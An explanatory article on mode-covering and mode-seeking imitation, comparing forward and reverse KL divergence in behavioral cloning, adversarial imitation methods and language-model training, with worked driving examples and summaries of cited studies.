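# Mode Covering and Mode Seeking in Imitating Human Behavior

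## Human behavior as a distribution to imitate

Mode covering and mode seeking are terms from statistics and machine learning for two ways of approximating something varied. In imitation learning, a system learns to act from recordings of people, who do different things in the same situation, some of them rare and some of them bad. A mode-covering imitator gives some probability to every way of behaving in the recordings, even if it must also give probability to actions in between that nobody took. A mode-seeking imitator concentrates on some of those ways and gives the others little or no probability. Researchers also use these terms for language models, which learn from human writing, when trying to explain why an assistant's answers to the same question are often so similar.

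The recordings are called demonstrations. The demonstration distribution for a given situation lists the actions that demonstrators take there and the frequency of each. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a road, and 50% of drivers pass it slowly on the left, 30% pass slowly on the right, 15% wait for the road to clear, and 5% squeeze past at speed. Suppose also that 60% of drivers roll through a stop sign at an empty crossroads and 40% stop fully. The worst behavior is the rarest at the obstacle but the most common at the stop sign, so a method that favors common actions will improve the driving at the obstacle and worsen it at the stop sign.

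### Why people's actions differ

Some of the variation in human behavior is unrelated to its quality. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that the same observation can allow several good actions, that people have different styles, and that recordings miss some of what influences their actions. For example, a driver who passes on the right may have seen a cyclist outside the camera's view. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, also attribute variation to differences in skill and to clumsy controls, which add noise to the movements of a person guiding a robot arm.

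Differences in skill are easiest to see where researchers have graded them. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), six people controlled robot arms remotely and supplied 50 demonstrations each. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The weaker operators took longer on the same tasks, and data pooled from several people typically contains mistakes such as missed grasps. A system that learns from all 300 demonstrations also learns from the mistakes.

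Drivers differ from one another in a fairly stable way. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator for up to four drives each, varying the lane layout and the share of automated trucks. Lasting differences between drivers accounted for 52–61% of the variance in the main driving measures, while the experimental conditions and the order of the drives together accounted for 2–10%. Most participants were under 30, and they were recruited through emails to university students, so drivers in general may well differ more. *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors* (2024) also found stable differences. It fitted a car-following model to each half of the same drive, and the two sets of parameters were closer to each other than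 the sets of two different drivers.

The same person's behavior also varies considerably. When Chen and colleagues estimated the time gap that a driver wants to keep from the vehicle ahead, only 16% of the unexplained variance was between drivers. Another 29% was between drives by the same person, and 55% was between episodes within a single drive. Some of that 55% is estimation error, since an episode could be as short as 15 seconds. With episodes of at least 30 seconds, the share between drivers rose to 37%, but most of the variance was still within the same person.

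Some of the apparent randomness in human behavior may come from causes that nobody recorded. Wang and Wilson (2026) tested this in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* by giving participants exactly the same choice between two slot machines twice, some minutes apart, without telling them. If a person picks the worse-looking machine with probability p, purely by chance, the two choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If what is on the screen settles the choice, they never differ. The participants' choices differed at a rate between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimate that the stimulus determined at least 14% of the variability in this kind of exploratory choice, which leaves up to 86% as random. The 86% is an upper limit because something that isn't on the screen, such as a passing mood, could also settle a choice.

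An imitator that cannot tell who is driving combines all these sources into one set of percentages. The 60% at the stop sign might mean that six drivers in ten always roll through, or that every driver does so six times in ten. The two populations look identical at a single sign but differ over ten signs in a row. In the first population, 60% of drivers roll through all ten, whereas an imitator that chooses independently at each sign does so on 0.6% of its journeys. Unless it also takes its own earlier actions into account, an imitator can match the human rate at each sign and still drive unlike any of the people it imitates.

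The amount of variety in a dataset has to be measured. Datres and colleagues grouped the action sequences that followed similar observations and counted the distinct groups. In five widely used simulated robot benchmarks, they found between 1.0 and 1.2 groups per situation. That is almost no variety, although other researchers had used these benchmarks to test whether policies can represent it. In their own tissue-grasping dataset, which was designed to include two ways of grasping, they found 1.5 groups for ten-step sequences and 2.3 for thirty-step sequences. The count depends on how many steps are treated as a single action.

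### Policy, mode and entropy

A policy is the imitator's probability distribution over actions in each situation, with q(a|s) the probability of action a in situation s. For human demonstrators, p(a|s) is the share who take action a in situation s. An exact copy has q = p for every action and situation.

A mode is a distinct way of behaving in which probability is concentrated. Datres and colleagues make this precise by requiring that the actions people take in a situation fall into a finite number of sets, with a gap between every two. Each set is one mode. Passing the obstacle on the left with 40 centimeters to spare and passing it on the left with 50 belong to the same mode. Passing on the right is another mode, separated from the first by the obstacle.

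Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(a|s) ln p(a|s), summed over the actions a.

Entropy is zero if everyone does the same thing and largest if all actions are equally common. For the obstacle it is 1.14, about the same uncertainty as choosing among 3.1 equally common actions (e to the power 1.14). For the stop sign it is 0.67, just under the maximum of ln 2 = 0.69 for two actions.

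### The two directions of KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on which of the two comes first.

Forward KL = KL(human || imitator) = Σ p(a|s) ln [p(a|s) / q(a|s)]

Reverse KL = KL(imitator || human) = Σ q(a|s) ln [q(a|s) / p(a|s)]

Forward KL averages over what people do, and it grows very large when the imitator gives almost no probability to something people do. Reverse KL averages over what the imitator does, and it grows very large when the imitator does something people almost never do. Both are zero for an exact copy and positive for everything else, so an imitator flexible enough to become an exact copy would, with enough data, learn the same distribution under either. The direction matters when the imitator cannot match human behavior exactly. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates this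 with a policy that can represent only one peak and has to fit a distribution with two.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, write each direction as two terms, which shows more clearly what each one rewards:

Forward KL = −(average of ln q over human actions) − H(p)

Reverse KL = −(average of ln p over the imitator's actions) − H(q)

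In forward KL, H(p) depends only on human behavior, so training can't change it. Minimizing forward KL therefore means giving high probability to the recorded actions, which is what behavioral cloning does. Behavioral cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats each recorded situation as a question and the recorded action as its answer, and fits the policy by maximum likelihood, using only the recordings. Reverse KL is harder to use because it requires the human probability of each action the imitator tries, and recordings contain actions without their probabilities. Ke and colleagues get around this by training a second model to estimate the ratio between the human and imitator distributions, or by asking the expert during training.

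### Three imitators at the obstacle

Three possible imitators of the drivers at the obstacle are one that copies their behavior exactly, one that drops only the reckless 5% and keeps the rest in proportion, and one that always passes on the left.

| Imitator | Left | Right | Wait | Squeeze past | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
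| Drops the reckless 5% | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0% | infinite | 0.05 |
| Always passes left | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.69 |

For the imitator without the reckless drivers, the forward sum contains the term 0.05 × ln(0.05/0), which is infinite, so the whole sum is infinite however well the imitator matches the other actions. In the reverse sum, the reckless action has weight zero and adds nothing. Each of the other three actions has 1/0.95 times its human probability, so the total is ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05. For the imitator that always passes left, the reverse sum has a single term, 1 × ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69.

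Forward KL thus gives the same score to an imitator that has lost only its reckless driving and one that has lost half of everything people do. Reverse KL gives them different scores, because an imitator that keeps a share m of human behavior, in the original proportions, scores ln(1/m). This score depends only on how much behavior was lost, so losing a careful 5% of behavior would give the same 0.05 as losing the reckless 5%.

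*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image-generating models, makes the same observation term by term, but its conclusion that a policy can collapse to a single mode under reverse KL "without penalty" is too strong. An action the policy never takes does add exactly zero, but its probability has to go to the remaining actions, and that surplus adds 0.69 to the divergence in the example. In the two-term form, always passing left does better than the exact copy on the first term, 0.69 against 1.14, because it always takes the most common human action. The copy then subtracts an entropy of 1.14, which brings its total to zero, while always passing left subtracts nothing and stays at 0.69. Reverse KL on its own therefore does favor some variety, though its penalty for leaving out actions is small and finite.

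The infinities depend on a probability of exactly zero, which neural networks that choose among a fixed list of actions do not normally produce. If the imitator squeezes past once in a thousand times instead of never, forward KL falls from infinity to 0.15, and reverse KL stays at about 0.05. Conversely, if the exact copy is changed to drive straight into the obstacle 1% of the time, which no human in the example does, forward KL is only 0.01 and reverse KL is infinite.

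### Language models as imitators of writing

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in texts mostly written by people. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe this as a special case of behavioral cloning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so fitting the tokens by maximum likelihood also fits the distribution over whole texts. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) states the same equivalence.

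A base model, meaning a language model with this training and no other, is thus a forward-KL imitator of human writing. Its demonstrators are the people who wrote the texts in the collection, and nobody graded them, unlike Mandlekar's operators. If 5% of the writers who reach a certain sentence go on to something false or abusive, a model that matches the human distribution will do so 5% of the time too, provided that one samples from the model's own probabilities. A real model may not match it this closely. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where no available model fits the human distribution exactly. The best one stays within a fixed distance of it, but the one that next-token training selects gets further from it as the text grows longer.

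### Four ways to depart from an exact copy

Anyone who wants an imitator without the reckless 5% has several means of getting one.

- Changing the divergence, for instance from forward to reverse KL, leaves the human distribution as the target and alters only which errors are expensive.
- Sharpening acts on a finished policy: it raises the probabilities to a power above one and rescales them, as sampling at low temperature does, so that common actions become more common.
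- Filtering removes demonstrations that someone has judged poor before the imitation begins, and so changes the target itself.
- Adding a reward trains the policy to score well on some measure, usually with a penalty, of weight β, for moving away from an earlier model known as the reference policy.

At the obstacle, all four can shrink the reckless 5%, so the result alone doesn't show which one caused it. Their effects differ at the stop sign, where sharpening makes rolling through even more common. An imitator limited to one of the two behaviors gets a lower reverse KL by always rolling through (0.51) than by always stopping (0.92). Only a filter or a reward can favor the 40% who stop, because these add an outside judgment.

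The literature often conflates these. *SAGE* (2026), on training language models to reason with rewards for correct answers, uses "mode sharpening" for an effect of reward training under a reverse-KL penalty. But the solution of that objective multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the reward, so two answers with equal reward keep their old ratio. Sharpening in the sense above would widen that ratio. For example, squaring the probabilities turns 50 to 30 at the obstacle into 25 to 9.

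The word "reverse" is also confusing because it doesn't specify what the policy is being compared with. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the reverse KL in training from human preferences as mode-seeking, but that KL compares the policy with a reference policy, not with a record of human behavior. The same is true of the experiments in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), where reverse KL gave better results than forward KL on mathematics problems. Covering every mode would then mean keeping whatever variety the reference policy still had.

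*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more carefully separates the distribution that training should reach from the divergence minimized during training. It attributes mode collapse, the loss of most distinct behaviors so that repeated samples are nearly the same, to the reverse direction of the divergence when the model cannot represent its target. This claim covers one of the four means under one condition, and it does not apply to a model that has been sharpened or trained on filtered data.

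## Forward-KL imitation reproduces rare and poor behavior

Behavioral cloning and next-token prediction both use maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing forward KL. An imitator trained this way therefore copies people's mistakes at roughly the rate people make them.

### From maximum likelihood to forward KL

Consider one situation s and n independent recordings of what people did there. A policy q gives the whole set of recordings the probability q(a₁|s) × q(a₂|s) × … × q(aₙ|s), and maximum likelihood means choosing the q that makes this product largest. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n turns the product into an average without changing which q is best:

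L(q) = (1/n) Σ ln q(aᵢ|s), summed over the recordings.

Many recordings show the same action. If p̂(a|s) is the share of recordings that show action a, collecting equal terms gives

L(q) = Σ p̂(a|s) ln q(a|s), summed over the actions.

Replacing ln q with ln p̂ − ln(p̂/q) then splits the sum in two:

L(q) = −H(p̂) − KL(p̂ || q)

H(p̂) is fixed, so the policy with the highest likelihood is the one with the lowest forward KL from the recorded shares.

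This calculation doesn't depend on whether an action is good. At the stop sign, 60% of drivers roll through, and an imitator that does the same 60% of the time scores L = −0.67. An imitator that stops 99% of the time drives better but scores −2.77, because it gives only 1% probability to rolling through, which is what most drivers did. The difference of 2.09 is the second imitator's forward KL.

A real dataset has many situations, and the average weights each one by how often it appears in the recordings. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that cloning matches people's actions but does nothing to make the imitator reach the same situations as people. This becomes important when data are scarce.

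The equivalence holds for whole runs as well as whole texts. The world responds to a given action with the same probabilities whether a human or an imitator takes it, so those probabilities cancel in the ratio inside the KL divergence, leaving one term per step. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) uses this to show that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains further on chosen answers, minimizes forward KL over whole answers. Fine-tuning therefore covers the full range of chosen answers, including any poor ones.

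### Enough data brings the human error rate

With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model learns the human distribution, so the reckless 5% at the obstacle stays at 5%.

Rohatgi and colleagues bound the speed of this convergence, using a result from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. If the human distribution is one of M candidate models and training uses n complete runs or texts, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and human distributions is at most 2 ln(M/δ)/n. This distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible runs, where p and q are a run's probabilities under the two distributions. The length of the runs does not appear in the bound.

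Rohatgi and colleagues use the bound to limit how much worse an imitator can be than humans. For any score between 0 and 1, the imitator's average is at most one Hellinger distance below the human average. Applying the same inequality to one minus the score shows that the imitator's average is also at most one Hellinger distance above. If a run scores 1 when it contains reckless driving and 0 otherwise, the average score is the rate of reckless runs, so the imitator's rate must be within one Hellinger distance of the human rate. With a million candidate models, 10,000 runs guarantee with 99% confidence that the gap is at most 6 percentage points, and a million runs guarantee at most 0.6.

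Trained policies can come reasonably close to reproducing each behavior as often as it was demonstrated. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) trained a flexible policy on demonstrations with several modes, in a driving simulator and a task of pushing blocks to targets. The policy covered every demonstrated mode, though in a few cases not at the demonstrated frequency.

### How a rare fault adds up over a sequence

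A fault that is rare in any one decision can become common over many. Suppose a run consists of 20 decisions, each with an independent 5% chance of a reckless choice. The chance of a run with no reckless choices is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so 64% of runs contain at least one, and 26% contain two or more. At this rate, a run is more likely than not to contain a reckless choice after 14 decisions. With a 1% chance per decision, the same is true after 69.

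An exact copy does no worse here than the people it copies. If the drivers' choices are independent, 64% of their runs also contain at least one reckless choice.

The 64% figure depends heavily on faults being independent across decisions. With the rate fixed at 5% per decision, the share of runs that contain a fault can range from 5% to 100%. The low end occurs when one driver in twenty is reckless at every decision and the others never are, and the high end occurs when every driver takes exactly one risk per run, at a random moment.

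As at the stop signs, an imitator with no memory of its earlier choices can't reproduce these differences, and it produces 64% whichever population it learned from. Rohatgi and colleagues use a memoryless model of people whose actions depend on their history as an example of a model class that does not contain the human distribution. In such cases, the gap between the trained model and the best model in the class can grow with sequence length. They prove that, in the worst case, no training objective that sums a separate loss for each step avoids this growth. A different estimator avoids it in theory but is computationally impractical.

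Giving the imitator its own history helps it reproduce behavior that depends on context, as *Behavior Transformers* found by comparing versions with and without history on a dataset with three modes. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) argues that a full history makes long runs slow to generate and hard to control. Its method instead learns a short list of numbers, called a style, for each demonstrated run and gives it to the policy at every step. A run with a reckless driver's style can then stay reckless throughout. Language models already receive the text so far, so a careless opening can make a careless continuation more likely, as it presumably does among human writers.

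Errors are also not independent when one leads to others or when the actor corrects an earlier one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction to derive a success rate of pᵗ for t steps that each succeed with probability p. It then found in experiments that language models' accuracy changes over a long task and that the models may correct their mistakes.

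Correction is unreliable, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together on a task. The error that caused the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample contains only failures, the study doesn't show how often agents recover.

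### What limited data does to rare behavior

With few recordings, the model copies rare behaviors least reliably. If a dataset has 20 recordings of the obstacle, there is a 36% chance that none shows a driver squeezing past, and a fully flexible model would then give that action zero probability. If two recordings show it, the model gives it a 10% probability, twice the true rate.

| True human share | Recordings | Expected examples | Chance of no example | Standard error of the estimated share |
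|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 36% | 4.9 points |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | almost 0 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.1 points |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | almost 0 | 0.01 points |

If one person in a thousand shows a behavior, an estimate of that share from 1,000 recordings has a typical error about as large as the share itself. The same is true of rare good behavior, so a dataset too small to include the worst driver probably also lacks the driver who noticed a child behind a parked car.

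Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so a model has to generalize from similar ones. A neural network that chooses from a list also gives every action on it some probability, including actions no human took. Ke and colleagues write that forward KL has "no explicit penalty for generating outlier samples". It penalizes them only indirectly, because any probability they receive is taken from the recorded actions, and this penalty is small when there are few recordings. Giving 1% of the probability to actions no human took multiplies the likelihood of 20 recordings by 0.99²⁰ = 0.82, which creates little incentive to correct the error during training. Over 1,000 recordings the factor is 0.00004, and the incentive is strong. A model that is too simple to fit the data makes this error even with unlimited data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to drivers who pass an obstacle on both sides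 peaks at the obstacle.

A leaked action also takes the imitator into a situation the recordings don't cover. Suppose it has a 1% chance of erring at each step until its first error, and then errs at every later step. Over 20 steps it makes about 2 errors on average, instead of the 0.2 it would make if one error didn't lead to others. In the classic analysis of behavioral cloning, the total loss can therefore grow with the square of the run's length.

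*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that this is often too pessimistic for cloning by maximum likelihood. In its experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run, with rewards put on a common scale. The experts were trained programs, though, and people are more variable. For experts who act partly at random, the paper proves that the quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case when rewards accumulate at every step. It disappears only under conditions such as being able to recover from a bad action.

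Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether cloning does poorly with few demonstrations because of the direction of its KL divergence. They compared cloning with two methods that also match the situations the expert reaches, one using reverse KL and the other forward KL. On a simulated four-legged robot with 32 demonstrations, the average reward was 147 for cloning, 5,984 for the reverse-KL method and 6,365 for the forward-KL method. Forward KL did as well as reverse KL here, so cloning did poorly because it did not match the situations the expert reaches. The experiment provides little evidence about mode covering itself because each expert was a single trained policy, and they write that testing the benefits of mode seeking would require experts with several modes.

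Small samples can also miss rare behavior in a finished model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. A test with 1,000 samples would miss a one-in-10,000 answer 90% of the time, and a service that handles a million such queries would produce about 100 of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of an unwanted behavior for each test query. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast rare failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested.

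### Why keep the whole distribution?

Users of simulations need the rare and bad behavior too. Someone testing a self-driving car wants simulated traffic to include the 5% of drivers who squeeze past at speed. An exact copy of human driving would produce about 50 of them in 1,000 encounters, while an imitator that leaves out reckless drivers would produce none. For the same reason, simulated survey respondents have to vary as people do.

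An exact copy also gives usable probabilities. If a car's planning software needs the chance that an oncoming driver will squeeze past, the copy gives the correct 5%. Sharpening by squaring the probabilities would give 0.7%, making the software underestimate the danger sevenfold. A base model's probabilities, however, reflect how likely people are to write something, not how likely it is to be true.

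Coverage can help even when the goal is to act well, if something else chooses among the options. The best-known case is AlphaGo, which in 2015 became the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy by maximum likelihood on about 28 million positions from human games. It predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then trained a copy further by reinforcement learning against its own earlier versions. When the two policies played each other without looking ahead, the reinforcement-learned one won more than 80% of the games. Yet AlphaGo played better when the weaker, human-imitating policy guided its search.

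The search prefers moves with a high estimated value plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the policy's probability for the move, shrinks each time the search tries the move, and grows with the square root of the number of visits to the position. If a policy cuts a good move's probability from 10% to 0.1%, the move's bonus before the search first tries it falls to a hundredth, and the position needs 10,000 times as many visits to restore it. A policy that concentrates on one move can keep the search from examining a better one.

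Silver and colleagues say the result is "presumably" because people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. This fits how the search works, but the ratings they publish for seven variants of AlphaGo do not include one that searches with the reinforcement-learned policy. They also do not describe flattening that policy's probabilities to see whether the search improved, which would have tested the explanation directly. Another possible explanation is that the reinforcement-learned policy was less accurate in positions that seldom came up in its games against itself. The human games came from players ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online server, so the policy trained on them covered the variety among strong players, not among all Go players.

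Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, needed no more than 24 hours of training to beat a version trained on human games. The 2016 result therefore shows that one particular reinforcement-learned policy was a poor guide for search, not that imitating people is the best way to get variety.

A similar pattern appears when language models learn to reason. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so the variety of the starting model's answers limits what it can find. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell as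 training went on, and the base model did better than the trained model when both had many attempts. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), training eventually solved fewer questions than sampling the starting model the same number of times.

Other results make the loss look smaller or less certain. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent drop in variety at 1, 5 and 10 attempts, although ten attempts may be too few to reveal a gap that appears only after many more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the base model led by only 68.3% to 66.8% at 256 attempts, and a hybrid of the two models reached 72.5%. The paper also cautions that its results do not show that lost diversity caused the difference in coverage.

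Some of the base model's success at large k may also be luck. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that many attempts can produce accidental correct answers when few answers are possible. Random guessing among 100 answers gives at least one correct answer in 256 attempts 92% of the time. A lead of one or two points at k = 256 is therefore weak evidence that the base model can solve the problem in more ways.

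## Reverse-KL imitation settles on some behaviors and omits others

Reverse KL penalizes omissions only lightly, so an imitator that minimizes it but can't match human behavior exactly tends to copy some behaviors well and omit others.

### One Gaussian and two human modes

Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left and on the right equally often. Let x be a driver's sideways position when passing, with the obstacle at 0. Positions on the left follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean −3 and variance 1, and positions on the right follow the same curve centered at +3. The imitator can represent only one Gaussian, so it can't match both sides.

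Under forward KL, the best Gaussian has exactly the same mean and variance as the human positions. The mean is 0. The variance is 10 (1 + 3²), because positions have a variance of 1 around the center of each side, and each center is 3 from the middle. This Gaussian is highest at the obstacle. About 25% of the imitator's passes fall within 1 of the middle, compared with 2.3% of human passes.

Reverse KL has no such formula, but a numerical search finds that the best Gaussian closely matches one human mode, say the right. Since only half of the drivers go right, the human density is about half the Gaussian's wherever the Gaussian puts its probability. The logarithm of q/p is then about ln 2 at almost all of those positions, and its average is 0.69.

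| Imitator | Passes within 1 of the center | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy (two modes) | 2.3% | 0 | 0 |
| One Gaussian, mean 0, variance 10 | 25% | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Copy of the right mode | 2.3% | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The reverse KL of 0.69 for a copy of one side is only slightly lower than the centered Gaussian's 0.94, and the difference depends on how far apart the human modes are. If the modes move to −2.5 and +2.5, a centered Gaussian with standard deviation 2.4 has the lower reverse KL, at 0.48 compared with 0.68 for the copy. This centered imitator puts 32% of its passes within 1 of the obstacle, compared with 6.7% for humans. The order switches when the modes are at about ±2.8. Reverse KL heavily penalizes only actions that people almost never take, and two bell curves this close together leave some human probability between them.

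### Which mode the imitator keeps

Now suppose the modes are back at −3 and +3, but 70% of drivers pass on the left and 30% on the right. Copying the left mode gives a reverse KL of ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 and copying the right mode gives ln(1/0.3) = 1.20, so the best single Gaussian copies the more common behavior. Training may not find it, because it changes a policy in small steps. Near the right mode, the human density is 0.3 times a bell curve. The factor of 0.3 shifts the log density by a constant and doesn't change its slope, so a policy that starts there gains nothing from a small step to the left and stays on the right. Ke and colleagues likewise note that the mode an imitator ends up with depends on both where training starts and the mixture of modes.

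A bad starting point can also leave the imitator between the modes. With equal modes at −3 and +3, a centered Gaussian with standard deviation 2.7 has a reverse KL of 0.84. This is higher than the reverse KL from copying one side, but any small change to the Gaussian's mean or variance increases it further, so training can stop there. About 28% of this imitator's passes are within 1 of the obstacle, slightly more than with the forward-KL solution.

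Reverse-KL imitation doesn't take into account which behavior is better. If the 70% majority pass on the side where they can't see oncoming traffic, the single Gaussian that minimizes reverse KL is also centered on that side.

Whether the lost mode matters depends on the task. Ke and colleagues argue that imitating any one mode is often enough, and that dropping modes is a safe way to fail because the imitator still does something the demonstrators have done. But the imitator is only as safe as the mode it keeps. Datres and colleagues point out that a robot arm can often reach the same point in several ways, and that an imitator which has kept only one of them has no alternative when an obstacle or joint limit rules it out.

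### Learning the ratio from a classifier

The calculations above used the human probabilities, which nobody knows in a real task. The usual way around this is to train a classifier, also called a discriminator, and to repeat three steps:

1. The imitator acts for a while, and the training program stores each situation it reached together with the action it took.
2. The classifier learns to tell these situation–action pairs from the human ones.
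3. The classifier's output becomes a reward, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning to earn more of it.

Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, explain why a classifier is enough to estimate ln(p/q), where p and q are how often a pair occurs among humans and in the imitator's own runs. If the classifier sees equal numbers of human and imitator pairs, its log-odds that a pair is human estimate this quantity. For example, suppose human drivers squeeze past the obstacle in 50 of 1,000 encounters and the imitator does so in 100 of 1,000. A third of the 150 squeezes are human, so the ideal classifier gives a squeeze a one-third chance of being human. The odds are 1 to 2, and their logarithm is −0.69, which equals ln(5%/10%).

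With ln(p/q) as the reward, the imitator's average reward equals minus the reverse KL, so increasing the average reward lowers the reverse KL. The reward is positive for behaviors that people produce more often than the imitator does and negative for those they produce less often.

The policy update is a policy-gradient step, which raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than average and lowers the rest. It needs only samples of the imitator's behavior, not a formula for how the world responds. The reward counted for an action includes reward from later situations, because the action affects which situations the imitator reaches.

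Arenz and Neumann describe two reasons why this loop is often unstable. The ratio is hard to estimate in situations that neither the humans nor the current policy visit. The reward is also valid only for the current policy. If the imitator passes on the right too rarely, it gets a positive reward for doing so, but after one large update it may pass on the right too often, and the old reward still encourages it to do so more. They derive a bound on reverse KL that guarantees an improvement even after large updates, if the classifier is ideal. They also show that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an existing method, already fits their scheme. The original justification for AIRL was that it follows the gradient of maximum likelihood, which corresponds to forward KL. Arenz and Neumann argue that AIRL's gradient agrees with the maximum-likelihood gradient only after the policy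 matches the demonstrations perfectly.

*Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues, 2021) does without the classifier. It starts from the two-term form of reverse KL, in which the imitator should take actions that are common among humans and keep its own entropy high. The method fits a model of the human density once, from the recordings, and uses its logarithm as a fixed reward. Reinforcement learning then maximizes this reward plus a bonus for spreading out over situations and actions. However, estimating a density from a few demonstrations is hard, and the bonus is a loose lower bound on the entropy, with adjustable weights. With too little weight on the bonus, the best policy would repeat only the most common human behavior, so the variety of the imitator's behavior depends on that weight as well as on the divergence.

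Sampling error particularly affects reverse KL. Ke and colleagues note that estimating it requires a classifier to learn a function with no upper limit, so an accurate estimate may need exponentially many samples. Their estimate is also a lower bound on the true divergence, so a policy can look closer to the humans than it is.

### The f-divergence family

Forward and reverse KL belong to a larger family. An f-divergence has the form

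D_f(p, q) = Σ q · f(p/q), summed over situation–action pairs,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −ln u gives reverse KL. With f(u) = ½|u − 1| the result is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences, from the humans and from the imitator to the midpoint between them. It never exceeds ln 2, so an omission and an invention both have a limited cost. For the drivers at the obstacle, it gives 0.02 to the imitator that drops the reckless 5% and 0.22 to the one that always passes left.

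Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a widely used classifier-based method, minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence plus an entropy bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) minimizes reverse KL, and build a forward-KL counterpart, FAIRL, that differs from AIRL only in its reward.

| Method | Divergence | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
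| Behavioral cloning | Forward KL | Actions, in situations that the demonstrators reached |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | Situation–action pairs |
| AIRL | Reverse KL | Situation–action pairs |
| FAIRL | Forward KL | Situation–action pairs |

DAgger asks the expert what to do in situations the imitator has reached. Ghasemipour and colleagues classify it as forward KL over the collected situations, which is the loss it trains on. Ke and colleagues classify it under total variation because that loss is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the expert's and the imitator's whole runs.

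The three classifier-based methods turn the same ratio p/q into different rewards:

| Human frequency ÷ imitator frequency | AIRL reward | GAIL reward | FAIRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | −0.1 | −23 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −1.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0.05 |

The bottom row shows that FAIRL is mode-covering. An action that the imitator takes a hundred times as often as people do receives a penalty of 4.6 under AIRL and GAIL and none under FAIRL. FAIRL gives large penalties to pairs that people visit much more often than the imitator does. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the effect as covering human behavior gradually, from rare situations to common ones.

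### Experiments on reverse-KL imitation

Ke and colleagues tested their claim on problems small enough to check every possible policy. In one, an expert chooses between actions a and b with equal probability and never takes a third action, c. The imitator must be one of three policies: A always takes a, B always takes b, and M takes a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. If ε = 0.1, M takes c 80% of the time, but its forward KL is only ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.6, while A has an infinite forward KL because it never takes b. Forward KL therefore favors a policy that mostly does what the expert never does. Reverse KL favors A, which has a reverse KL of 0.69, while M's is infinite because it sometimes takes c. The Jensen–Shannon divergence favors A when ε is below 0.25, where M takes c more than half the time, and M when ε is above 0.25.

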